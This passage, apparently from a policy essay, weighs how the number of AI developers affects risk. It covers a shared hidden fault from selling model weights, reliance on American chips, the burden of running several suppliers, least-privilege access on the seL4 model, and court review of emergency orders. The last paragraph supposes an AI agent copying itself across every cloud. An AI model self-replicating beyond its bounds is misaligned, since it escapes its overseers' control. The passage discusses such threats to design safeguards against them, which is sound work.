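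Selling the leader's weights to its rivals could also give every developer the same hidden fault. Suppose the sale raises the number of capable developers from three to five. That would ordinarily cut the risk from 12.4% to 10.2%, but the benefit disappears if the possibility of a shared fault raises *c* from 10% to just over 12%. The sale could still be worthwhile if rivals could not otherwise catch up with the leader, provided that the buyers inspect the weights and keep developing their own models.

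A developer in a third jurisdiction would help most with the clearest weakness found by the tests, but may be the hardest to get. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. A European or Japanese developer would also rely on chips designed by American companies. Developers there can generally buy these chips without an American license now, but the US government could change its rules.

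Variety also has drawbacks. Rausand and Lundteigen report that using different kinds of equipment earns a lot of credit on safety checklists, but some industries avoid it because complicated systems make maintenance mistakes more likely. An army that used four companies' models would have to train people on all four and make the models work together. In a crisis, confusion among them could help a plotter.

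Other measures limit the damage whatever the number of developers. Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a similar principle in computer security. Its example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each program access only to what that program needs, so someone who breaks into one program can't automatically reach the rest. A ministry could treat its AI suppliers the same way, by giving the model that answers letters access only to letters.

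Requiring a court to approve orders that bind several developers would cost almost no money and would address the test on which American developers do worst. But in an emergency, such as an AI agent copying itself across every cloud, the government might have to stop all the developers within an hour. The law could let an urgent order take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless a judge approved it. This exception would have to exclude orders whose effects a judge couldn't undo, such as an order to hand over a model's weights.
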